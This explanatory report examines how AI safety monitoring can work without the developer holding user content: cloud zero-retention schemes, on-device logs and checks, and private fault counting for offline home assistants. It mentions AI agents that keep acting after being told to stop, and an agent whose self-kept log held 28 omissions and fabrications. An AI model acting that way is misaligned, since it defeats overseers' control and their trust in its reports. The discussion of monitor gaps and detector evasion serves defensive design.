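OpenAI's servers process a customer's requests, but the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together for signs such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after being told to stop. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, and uses this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records.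 To appeal, the customer can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, even for zero-retention customers, and has staff check them. The law requires it to report such abuse.

OpenAI's documentation for business customers contains two broader exceptions. OpenAI may decide that a customer can't use a model with zero retention, and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, where only software examines it unless the law requires otherwise. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may also keep flagged content and have people read it. It has to notify the customer in writing beforehand. OpenAI therefore also wants to be able to keep and read records in serious enough cases, so it disagrees with Anthropic less than the announcement suggested.

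According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI began to roll out the system on 22 September.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November, and the 30-day rule remains the default for customers who don't use it.

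With the new system, Claude still runs on a server, but the prompts and answers go to the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has arrived there. Anthropic's software examines a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report and investigates.

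When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the software that looks for misuse, and the data do not leave the cloud company's environment.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that alerts go directly to the customer, but not what Anthropic learns from them. The general clause about keeping flagged conversations for up to two years also seems to apply to the new system, since it covers zero-retention arrangements and makes no exception. If so, Anthropic's promise to keep no copies does not cover flagged conversations, which are the ones that matter most.

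While customers waited for the system, Anthropic let eligible ones use its Fable models with zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, software still checked each request as it arrived, and the company could withdraw the arrangement if somebody misused it. For some weeks, then, Anthropic accepted the gap that it had given as the reason for the 30-day rule. That may have been sensible for established companies using the models internally, but vetting those companies does not stop criminals from logging in with stolen employee credentials, a risk Anthropic had also warned about.

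| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Detection across sessions | Yes, over at least 30 days | Yes, across related requests | Yes, over a moving window |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees the type and severity | The customer's staff |
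| What outsiders can check | Eligible customers can get a log of who accessed their data | Outside assessors have begun to examine OpenAI's monitoring systems | The customer's cloud log shows each use of its key |

The last row is the weakest for all three. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, every operation that Anthropic performs with a customer's key appears in the customer's own cloud log. A bank can therefore see when Anthropic's software unlocked its data, but it can't see how much misuse the software missed. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company invited four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring. Their work could eventually show how well Private Safety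 Processing detects misuse. The two newer systems show that companies can build monitoring without holding the content, but nobody has yet published results showing that it works as well as the 30-day rule.

### What customers objected to

Anthropic predicted in one of its risk reports that data retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

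According to Anthropic, most of these customers accepted the reason for monitoring but objected to who would hold and read the data. A company that gives sensitive data to another firm may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Some information, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, is subject to access rules that would exclude an Anthropic reviewer. Anthropic responded by moving the storage to the customer's cloud account and letting the customer's own staff review the alerts. It also stressed that it had never trained on business data without permission, though this doesn't address the objection about who holds and reads the data.

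Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who want this control pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also lose some features, including large batches of requests, and have to investigate the alerts themselves. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves this burden rather than removing it. In his view, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the details of the case and the developer to keep the alert.

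Large companies can take on this work. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that security chiefs from a banking group spent months considering who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. Households have no security staff to do this, and neither company designed its system for them.

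### What an offline assistant could borrow

The most transferable idea for offline assistants is to examine content where it already is and send out only a short result. Private Safety Processing reduces a series of conversations to a type and a severity. An offline assistant could similarly examine its own recent commands and report "lock command reversed at once, high severity", without sending a transcript. The separate route for appeals would also work, since a household that wanted help could choose to send the developer one recording.

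Privacy would be easier to verify than in the cloud. A researcher can put an offline assistant on a test network and record everything it sends, whereas a bank using a cloud service has to trust that only software reads its prompts on a server it doesn't own. But anyone who buys the device also gets the detector and can privately test ways to evade it.

The developer of an offline assistant would have much less power than a cloud company to insist on monitoring. Every cloud request has to pass through a server, so the company can refuse to serve a customer who won't accept monitoring. A household that owns an offline assistant can disconnect it from the internet and keep using it. The developer would also generally need the household's consent to receive even a two-word alert, whereas a cloud customer already sends the company the whole request.

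Detection over time would also find fewer of the faults that matter. The cloud systems look for a series of related requests, and one customer's storage will often contain the whole series. The door fault is so rare that the chance that any of the 100,000 homes would have it twice in the same year is only about 6%. Software that searched each home's history for a repeated pattern would almost never find one, however long it kept the records, because the pattern exists only across homes. The method would work better for a recogniser that keeps mishearing the same person's accent, because that fault repeats within one home.

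Alerts without content could not fill this gap on their own. Even if every household consented, software that wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected homes each month would again produce about 1,000 false alarms for ten real cases, and this time the developer would have no recordings to tell them apart. The monthly total would not help much either, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 30 from month to month by chance, and a new fault that added ten alerts would go unnoticed.

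Residents know what they asked the assistant to do, though they can't investigate as a security team would. If the assistant asked the next morning whether anyone had meant to unlock the door at 23:10, they could usually answer, whereas a professional reviewer with only the transcript would see a valid command. At the same error rate, an unaffected home would get such a question about once every eight years, which is little burden. The developer could learn from the answers if households agreed to share them.

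This works for faults, but less well for deliberate misuse. A company has a security team to review what another employee did, but in a home, the person who manages the assistant and receives its alerts may be the one using it to spy on a partner or lock them out.

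## Keeping logs and safety checks on the device

An offline assistant can store evidence of a fault locally until somebody needs it, and it can check a risky command before acting on it. Neither requires sending data to the developer.

Cars already keep evidence on the device. Since July 2024, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022), new cars in the EU have needed an event data recorder, which stores data from just before and during a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the technical rules. The recorder continually overwrites a short buffer in temporary memory. If the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag fires, it copies the data to permanent memory.

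### Recording the door command

An assistant needs different triggers. Sensors can detect a crash, but a misheard command causes no error, so a recorder triggered only by errors would miss the door fault. The recorder could instead log every command with serious consequences, such as opening a lock, whether or not anything seems wrong. It could also record an event when a local check blocks a command, when somebody reverses a command within ten seconds, and when a resident reports a problem. Requests for music or timers would leave no record.

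For the bedtime command, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 412, at 23:10:04 | When the assistant unlocked the door |
| Software version | 3.2 | Whether similar reports involve the same version |
| Source | Voice, wake-word score 0.97 | Nobody used the phone app |
| Candidate texts | "Unlock the front door" (0.51), "lock the front door" (0.46) | The recogniser almost chose the opposite command |
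| Lock, before and after | Locked, unlocked | The command changed the state of the door |
| Reply | Beep | The resident got no spoken warning |
| Next minute | No command | Nobody corrected the mistake by voice |

An investigator could conclude from these entries that the assistant probably misheard somebody, but could not prove it, because a resident who did want to open the door might have left the same record. If the recogniser had assigned high confidence to the wrong text, the record would look ordinary.

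Six seconds of audio would usually be enough to tell what was said and whether the voice came from a resident or the television. Engineers could also test a fix by playing the recording to the updated software. But the recording would include anything else people were saying in the hall.

A sensible default would be to store only the fields in the table and leave out the audio to protect privacy. The device would have room for audio, since six seconds at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample take up about 190 kilobytes, and fifty such recordings would fit in 10 megabytes. Households that want audio could switch it on, and the device could delete each recording after two days, which gives them time to find the door open in the morning.

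The store should have a fixed size. With fifty slots, a household that unlocks its door by voice once a day would fill it in about seven weeks, and each new record would then overwrite the oldest. Car recorders work similarly, with room for at least three events, but UNECE requires them to lock the record of any crash in which an airbag fired, so that a later bump can't erase it. An assistant should likewise keep any record that a resident has marked. Otherwise, a television that repeatedly set off the assistant could cause that record to be overwritten.

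Car recorders store no audio or video, and UNECE's rules also leave out the location, the date and time, and the vehicle's identification number. An assistant's log can't easily omit the time, because a family needs it to identify an event.

### Protecting the log from changes

The device can encrypt each record so that it can only be read with a key the household holds, for example on a resident's phone. Somebody who steals the speaker then can't read the log, and neither can the developer. If the household loses the key, nobody can read the records.

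Encryption does not show whether somebody has deleted or replaced a record. A hash chain can. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log this way. In simplified form, the hash of record *n* is

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

where H is the hash function, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record and *r*ₙ stands for the contents. If somebody changes record 412, its hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash as well, it no longer matches the one stored in record 413. A program that checks the chain from the start can report the first break and whether a record is missing or altered.

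In *aiAuthZ*, the system can erase an old record's encrypted contents and still verify the chain, because the hashes cover a digest (itself a hash) of the contents and the rest of the row stays in place. Nobody can recover the contents afterward. A home assistant could do the same and keep less than 100 bytes for each old record. It should add a random number to the contents before hashing them, and later delete the number along with the contents. Otherwise, anyone could hash "unlock the front door" and see whether the result matched the stored digest.

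*aiAuthZ* also keeps the outcome of every decision permanently. That suits a company's audit, but a home assistant should erase the outcome and time as well, because a permanent list of door openings is itself sensitive.

Someone with full control of the device can rewrite the entire hash-chained log and recompute its hashes. Others can detect the change only if someone had saved the latest hash elsewhere, perhaps on another resident's phone. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log an operator keeps about itself still requires trust in that operator.

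A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the device never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself contained 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a similar recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

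In the door example, the lock could keep the outside log. If the lock recorded that the assistant opened it at 23:10 and the assistant has no record of this, the assistant's log is incomplete. Many other devices, like cheap lamps and heaters, keep no such log.

### Checking a command before acting on it

A log helps only after the assistant has unlocked the door by mistake. The assistant could prevent the mistake by asking "Unlock the front door?" and waiting for an answer, so that a resident who had asked it to lock the door could say no.

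Whether a confirmation step catches a mistake depends on what triggers it. *AdaHome* (2026), a home assistant built on small local models, asks for confirmation if a command is ambiguous. It would probably not ask here, since "unlock the front door" is clear. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) instead grades actions by risk, with lighting near the bottom and door locks near the top. It requires stronger confirmation for riskier actions, so it would catch the mistake.

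Such rules belong in ordinary program code. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six configurations of open-weight language models enforce them. Other software agents asked the models to unlock a front door when the data about the home did not permit it, for example because the last sign of a resident's presence was more than 30 seconds old.

| Protection | Forbidden requests that opened the door | Legitimate requests refused |
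|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 1% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| All conditions written in the instructions | 25% | 17% |
| A separate model as checker | 18% | 9% |
| Fixed rules in code | 0% | 0% |

The models often accepted values that were slightly wrong, such as a name with an extra space or a reading one or two seconds too old. The fixed rules took about a millisecond per decision on a mini PC that also ran Home Assistant. The models ran on a large graphics processor and took 0.4 to 5.4 seconds with the full written conditions.

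These tests involved unauthorised requests, often with false claims of permission, rather than misheard speech. The fixed rules would have allowed the bedtime command if the resident was at home and every other condition was met. They enforce only the conditions the developer wrote, so the developer still has to think of requiring confirmation.

Asking before every unlock would mean about 30 questions a month in a home that unlocks its door once a day, and people may start to say yes without listening. The assistant could ask only when the recogniser is unsure, but recognisers are often confident when they are wrong. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, tested ways to detect wrong words in meetings and dinner parties recorded by distant microphones. They set the threshold for flagging a word so that 70% of flagged words were wrong. A standard measure of the recogniser's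 uncertainty found only 4% to 18.5% of the wrong words, depending on the recordings. A detector trained for the task found 32.5% to 49.4% in three sets of recordings, but only 10% in the fourth.

Short commands are easier to recognise than talk at a dinner party, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a home assistant. An echoing hallway could still cause trouble. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a detector for missing words found 92% of the gaps in one test but only 24% when the speech had an echo.

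For the door, it could work better if the assistant asked the user only when the recogniser's two best candidates are opposite commands. This would catch the example in the table, as long as the correct text was among the candidates. The system by Saraswat and colleagues suggests another test, which is to compare the transcripts of two different recognisers. If they disagree, the first may have turned unclear speech into the nearest valid phrase, much as happened with "unlock".

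Users' corrections are further evidence of mistakes. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Apple that repairs a misheard request when the user repeats part of it. Similarly, if a user says "No, lock the front door", an assistant could lock the door and mark record 412 as a probable mistake.

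The device can learn from such corrections without keeping the conversation. The system by Saraswat and colleagues stores features such as background noise and speaking rate, but no audio or transcripts. They report a median added delay below 60 milliseconds, but their tests used a model with 14 billion parameters, which would not fit on an ordinary smart speaker. The device also gets no correction for the bedtime command if the resident hears a beep and goes to sleep.

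### What small screening models can do

A second model can screen what users ask or what the assistant is about to do. Three recent projects measured models small enough to run locally. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter for harmful prompts on three phones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) also tested a prompt filter, but on a desktop processor, limited to two virtual cores in one speed test. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) screened the actions of an AI agent that operates phone apps, and was timed on a recent high-end phone chip.

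| Model | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka and colleagues, prompt filter | Over 85% | Under 3% on its own test set | 135 ms |
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 66 million parameters | 77% | 10% | 28 ms |
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 500 million parameters | 71% | 4% | 179 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | 71% | 14% | 4.7 s |

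The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose many harmless prompts that looked dangerous, which makes false alarms more likely. On the test by Zhang and colleagues, the cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped 95.5% of violations, interrupted 7.6% of harmless tasks, and took about as long as the local model.

Memory is another limit. *Nexus* (2026) found that an 8 GB phone with other apps open had only 2.7 to 2.9 GB free, and that models generated text more slowly as the phone warmed up. The 2-billion-parameter model by Zhang and colleagues needs 3.67 GiB, so it wouldn't run on that phone in everyday use. Their 1.6-billion-parameter version needs only 1.10 GiB, but it stopped fewer than 60% of the violations when tested before being compressed for the phone. A cheap smart speaker usually has much less memory than a phone.

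None of these models is likely to catch the door fault, because "Unlock the front door" is a harmless sentence, and a model that compares the action with the request has only the misheard request to use. Screening models are more useful when a local LLM gives a child dangerous advice or does something nobody asked for.

False alarms also limit how strict a check can be. If the 100,000 homes each unlock the door by voice once a day, the assistants carry out about three million unlock commands a month, of which ten are mistakes. A check that wrongly stopped 4% of commands would block about 120,000 a month, or slightly more than one per home. At 14%, it would block more than four per home. Nobody has measured these models on lock commands, so the calculation only shows the scale of the problem.

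When a safety check is uncertain, the assistant should ask the user for confirmation. It should refuse outright only under fixed rules with clear conditions. An unnecessary refusal can lock someone out of their home, and it most affects people who cannot easily use a key or a phone, whereas answering a question takes a few seconds.

### A report that the household reads before sending

Suppose the family finds the door unlocked in the morning. A resident opens the assistant's log on a phone connected to the home network and finds record 412. When the resident chooses "report a problem", the device shows the exact file it would send, which excludes audio unless the resident adds it. The resident can play the recording, remove fields, write a comment, and then send the file or cancel. Such a report is much easier to justify under the ePrivacy rules than a nightly upload, because the resident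 asked the device to send it.

A resident can remove fields from a record and still let the developer check the rest. The device can hash each field with its own random number, then combine these hashes into a hash of the whole record. A resident who removes the time, for example, sends the hash of that field instead. The developer can then confirm that the remaining fields match the record's hash. This check would fail if residents rewrote the entries, so corrections and explanations belong in the comment.

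A device that never connects to the internet can write the same file to a USB stick or send it to a laptop by cable. The resident can then read the file and email it, or give it to a repair shop.

Car recorders provide a precedent for this. Under the European Commission's rules, investigators read the data through a standard connector in the car, or directly from the recorder if a crash has broken the connector. The recorder must not make the data available wirelessly or through any connection reachable without unlocking the car or using tools, and it must not supply information that links the data to a person. If an approval authority asks, manufacturers must explain to repairers and makers of diagnostic tools how to read and interpret the data. A similar requirement for assistants would let an independent expert examine a log if the developer had gone out of business or was in a dispute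 with the household.

### Who else can read the log

A log that stays in the home can still harm the people who live there. It can show a parent when a teenager came home, or an abusive partner when somebody went out. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, asked participants what they would do if a guest gained access to appointments, contacts and bills on their speaker. The situation was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how often this happens, but a shared device makes it possible.

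Several design choices reduce the risk. The assistant can delete records after a week instead of waiting for fifty newer ones to replace them. It can avoid identifying speakers, and let people read the log only when they are at home. It can also announce to everyone in the home when somebody reads or exports records.

These measures don't protect a person who lives with an abuser. The abuser is often at home, may manage the device and can pressure others to hand over a password. A button that deletes recent records would help a victim hide a trip to seek help, but it would also let an abuser delete evidence of locking the victim out. The device can't identify which resident needs protection. A short retention period is probably the better default, because the log exists to explain faults and a family usually notices an open door within a day or two.

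Police may also want the log. The developer of an offline assistant has no copy to give them, so they need the device and a way to decrypt its records. Car recorders show how pressure to widen access can grow. The EU's General Safety Regulation lets national authorities receive recorder data only for accident research and analysis. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga note that prosecutors and parties to civil cases could also find the data useful. *Unlock Smart Cars Data*, from ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, calls for recorders to store the place and date of crashes and for access to vehicle data in cases of traffic violations. Because lawmakers can later relax access rules, a household is better protected when an assistant doesn't store data than when it stores them with a promise about who may read them.

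Drivers cannot switch off a car's recorder, but the Cyber Resilience Act will require assistants to let users opt out of the security log. A household worried about its log can opt out, but it will then have no evidence if something goes wrong. In an abusive home, the person who controls the settings makes this choice for everyone.

### Checks that fail unnoticed

In *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that models on users' phones are outside the developer's control and that existing defences against tampering give only partial protection.

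Even if nobody interferes with it, a local check can't report the faults it misses. When a screening model misses a dangerous action, it raises no alert, so the failure looks the same as if nothing had happened. The device could test itself every week by running a stored recording of "lock the front door" through the recogniser and the checks, and switch on a warning light if the result was wrong. Similarly, inspectors must be able to verify at a roadworthiness test that a car's recorder is working.

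A self-test would reveal a check that had stopped running or an update that had broken the recogniser. It would probably miss the door fault, because a clean stored recording lacks the accents, echo and background noise of real homes. The test also covers only failures the developer knows to look for.

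## Counting failures without identifying households

Logs and local checks each cover a single home. To discover that the same fault occurred in ten out of 100,000 homes, the developer needs a total across all the homes, but it doesn't need to know which ones had the fault. Several methods can produce this total while hiding each home's answer. They suit an assistant that goes online only for updates, since each device can send one short message when it connects for an update.

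Suppose the monthly message reports only whether the assistant unlocked the front door by mistake. Assume for now that every household takes part and that every device can report this correctly, perhaps because it asked the residents the next morning. Ten devices should then report a mistaken unlocking in an average month.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Even a total can reveal information about a single household. If the number of homes reporting the fault rises from nine to ten when a new home joins, anyone who knows which home joined also knows that its door was open. Adding random noise to the published total can hide this. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one household's data can change the published result.

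*Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) gives the standard definition. Take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include one household's data. A randomised procedure A must satisfy, for every possible result *t*,

Pr[A(D) = *t*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) = *t*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the household's data have no effect on the result. If ε is 1, a result can be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with the household's data as without them. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. The limit holds even if somebody already knows every other household's answer.

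### Noise on every device

Social scientists have long used a technique called randomised response to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Applied to the assistant, each device sends its true answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" therefore has probability *p* if the fault occurred and 1 − *p* if it did not. The definition allows these two probabilities to differ by a factor of e^ε, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^ε, which gives

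*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, *p* is 0.73, so more than a quarter of the answers are false. The developer learns very little from one home's "yes", which raises the probability that the door was open from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000.

The developer can still estimate the total, because it knows how often the devices send false answers. If a share *f* of homes had the fault, the expected share of "yes" answers is *y* = *fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). Solving for *f* gives the corrected estimate, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) writes in terms of ε:

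estimate of *f* = (*y* − 1/(e^ε + 1)) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Each answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), whether the true answer is yes or no. The average of *n* answers has that variance divided by *n*, and the correction multiplies it by ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))². The variance of the estimate is therefore

e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² *n*)

With 100,000 devices and ε = 1, the developer would expect 26,894 "yes" answers if no door had opened by mistake, and 26,899 if ten had. That count varies by about 140 by chance. After the correction, the noise has a standard deviation of about 303 homes, so the developer could not detect the ten real cases.

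| Devices | True cases per month | Noise if every device adds it | Noise if added once to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 303 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 100 | 960 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 9,600 | 1.4 |

Adding devices makes the true cases easier to detect, but only slowly, because the noise also grows, with the square root of the number of devices. Even with 100 million devices, the 10,000 true cases are barely larger than the noise. The developer would need about 830 million devices for the cases to reach three times the noise. With only 100,000 devices, a fault would have to affect about 900 homes a month to reach that ratio.

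Asking for more detail increases the noise. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a formula for questions with *d* possible answers, in which the noise variance for a rare answer is proportional to e^ε + *d* − 2. If the device had to choose among 20 kinds of event, the noise on each count would rise from 303 to about 840.

The developer could instead accept weaker privacy. At ε = 9.3, the noise falls to about three homes, but a device would send a false answer only about once in 11,000 reports. About half of the "yes" answers would then be true, which would give the developer something close to a list of affected homes.

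### Noise added once

The last column of the table assumes that somebody adds up the true answers and then adds noise to the total. One household can change that total by at most one, so a little noise is enough to hide it. A suitable choice is the two-sided geometric distribution, which adds a whole number *k* with probability

(1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|*k*|, where α = e^(−ε)

Changing the total by one changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published figure is within two of the true total in 93% of months. The ten cases are now easy to see, and the noise is smaller than their usual month-to-month variation of about three.

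The noise can occasionally cause a false alarm. Suppose the developer investigates whenever the published figure reaches three in a month. If there were no faults, noise would trigger an investigation about once every 27 months.

The noise matters more when the developer divides the total into smaller groups. If it published a separate count for each of the 27 EU countries, the average country would have 0.4 cases and noise of 1.4. The developer could still compare two software versions reasonably well if each ran in half the homes.

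### Monthly reports use up the allowance

The values of ε add up when a household reports repeatedly. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 can amount to ε = 12 over the year, which means a result can be up to about 163,000 times as likely with a household's data as without them.

Suppose a device reports each month using randomised response, and its recogniser misunderstands one resident's accent and unlocks the door by mistake every month. Over a year, about nine of its 12 answers would be "yes", compared with about three from a device without the fault. Each answer reveals little, but the developer can distinguish the two homes fairly well from the whole series.

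To keep ε at 1 for the year, the developer could use a twelfth of it each month. Even if noise were added only once, to the total, its standard deviation would be 17, which would hide the ten cases. Quarterly publication would give about 30 cases with noise of 5.6. Annual publication would give 120 cases with noise of 1.4, but the fault would have been opening doors for a year by then.

For the door fault, the developer can do better by letting each device answer "yes" at most once a year. A household can then change only one of the 12 totals, and only by one, so monthly noise of 1.4 is enough for ε = 1 over the whole year. The cap loses almost no data, because hardly any home has this fault twice in a year. It would be a poor choice for the accent problem, because the totals would show how many homes were affected but not that the same homes had the problem every month.

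A published ε therefore means little unless the company also says what the guarantee covers. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which the guarantee currently applies to each upload separately. An analyst who wants it to cover a person for a week has to schedule that person's uploads accordingly. NIST, which issued final guidelines in 2025 on evaluating differential privacy, considers the technology relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge.

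### Totals that no single server can take apart

Somebody still has to add up the true answers. If the developer does this on an ordinary server, it can see every household's answer, and the household has to trust it to add the noise and delete the individual answers. Secure aggregation avoids this by using cryptography that reveals the sum to the server but none of the individual values.

In one early design, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its answer and the other subtracts. Every message looks random, but the numbers cancel in the sum. But if a device disconnects halfway, the numbers it shared with other devices no longer cancel, and the remaining devices have to help remove them in another round. The design therefore works poorly for a speaker that connects for only a minute to check for an update.

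Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, proposed a system in which the devices never have to coordinate with each other. Each device splits its answer into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers, run by different organisations. With two servers, the arithmetic might use remainders after division by 100,003, a prime number slightly larger than the number of devices:

| | Server A receives | Server B receives | Sum of the shares |
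|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 (yes) | 61,204 | 38,800 | 100,004, remainder 1 |
| Home 2 (no) | 17,350 | 82,653 | 100,003, remainder 0 |
| Server's total | 78,554 | 21,450 (remainder of 121,453) | 100,004, remainder 1 |

Neither server's share alone reveals whether the device reported a yes or a no, because the device chose the first share at random. When the two servers publish their totals, anyone can add them and see that one home had the fault.

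In this simple version, a hacked device could send shares of 5,000 and ruin the count. Prio therefore requires each device to attach a proof that its hidden answer is 0 or 1. The servers check the proof together without learning the answer, but they can't check whether the answer is true. Prio protects privacy as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all of them are. It doesn't add noise by itself, so differential privacy is a separate step.

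The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a successor. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) had reached its twentieth draft by October 2026 and is not yet a standard. The protocol uses two servers. For simple counts it can use Prio3, a modern version of Prio, which *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies separately. If each server adds its own noise, the guarantee holds even if one of them violates the protocol. For the door fault, this raises the noise from 1.4 to about 1.9, and the ten cases are still visible.

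The draft warns that the servers may see a device's network address even though they can't read its answer. If a device reported only after a fault, the report itself would reveal the fault, so every device should report on a regular schedule, even when the answer is no. The draft also warns that the developer could send thousands of fake reports with known answers and subtract them from the total to isolate one real home's answer, which is another reason to add noise.

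Late reports are a separate problem because the servers reject reports for a period once the developer has collected its total. A home that was offline throughout a holiday could be missing from that month's count. The developer has to choose between waiting for late reports and learning about the fault sooner.

The computing is cheap. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates that running one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week. The 100,000 assistants would take about 83 years to send that many reports. Finding an independent organisation to run the second server is harder, and *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes this as the main obstacle to earlier systems. Jones and Geoghegan's organisation, the Internet Security Research Group, offers to run the second server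 through a service called Divvi Up. The two operators also need separate infrastructure, because a cloud company that held unencrypted shares from both could put the answers back together.

### Processing in attested hardware

Another approach uses special processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which a program can work on data that even the server's operator can't read. The processor can also produce a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. Checking it, a step called attestation, shows whether the server is running the promised software.

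In Cheu and colleagues' system, each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process them. A key service gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The service and the programs both run in protected hardware, and the programs combine the data and add noise before any result leaves the hardware. Google publishes the code, and a public log records the approved versions, so Google can't secretly serve different software to one household.

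Besides adding up yes-or-no answers, this method can run a language model on whole transcripts and publish only the noisy totals. But the household has to trust the chip maker, and trust that it won't collude with Google. The system does not yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Outsiders also can't verify that the system deletes the uploads on time.

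Researchers regularly find new side channels, so *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines the hardware with secure aggregation. The server adds up encrypted answers and can decrypt only the sum, with noise included. Small committees of participating devices hold the pieces needed to decrypt it. Individual answers remain encrypted even if the hardware protection fails. Each device sends its answer in a single message, whereas Google's two earlier generations of secure aggregation needed phones to stay online for several rounds.

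| Method | Noise for 100,000 devices at ε = 1 | What protects one household's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 303 | The noise that its own device adds |
| Two servers | 1.9 | At least one honest operator |
| Attested hardware | 1.4 | The security of the chip and the published code |
| Secure aggregation in attested hardware | 1.4 or slightly more | Cryptography, with the hardware as a second barrier |

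For the developer of the 100,000 assistants, two servers are probably the best choice. Each device only has to answer yes or no, the devices are cheap, and households would not have to trust a particular chip. Randomised response is the simplest to build and needs no trusted server, but with so few devices it would miss the fault.

### What companies have deployed

Apple has used randomised methods on people's devices for years. Its *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes an early system with hundreds of millions of users, which is about how many such methods need before they begin to work for less common events.

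*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple learns what people request from Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji. Apple asks participating devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and devices sometimes answer at random. Apple adds enough randomness that hundreds of people must use the same term before it can be discovered. This protects someone who typed an unusual request, but it would also hide a fault in ten homes. The account doesn't give a value for ε.

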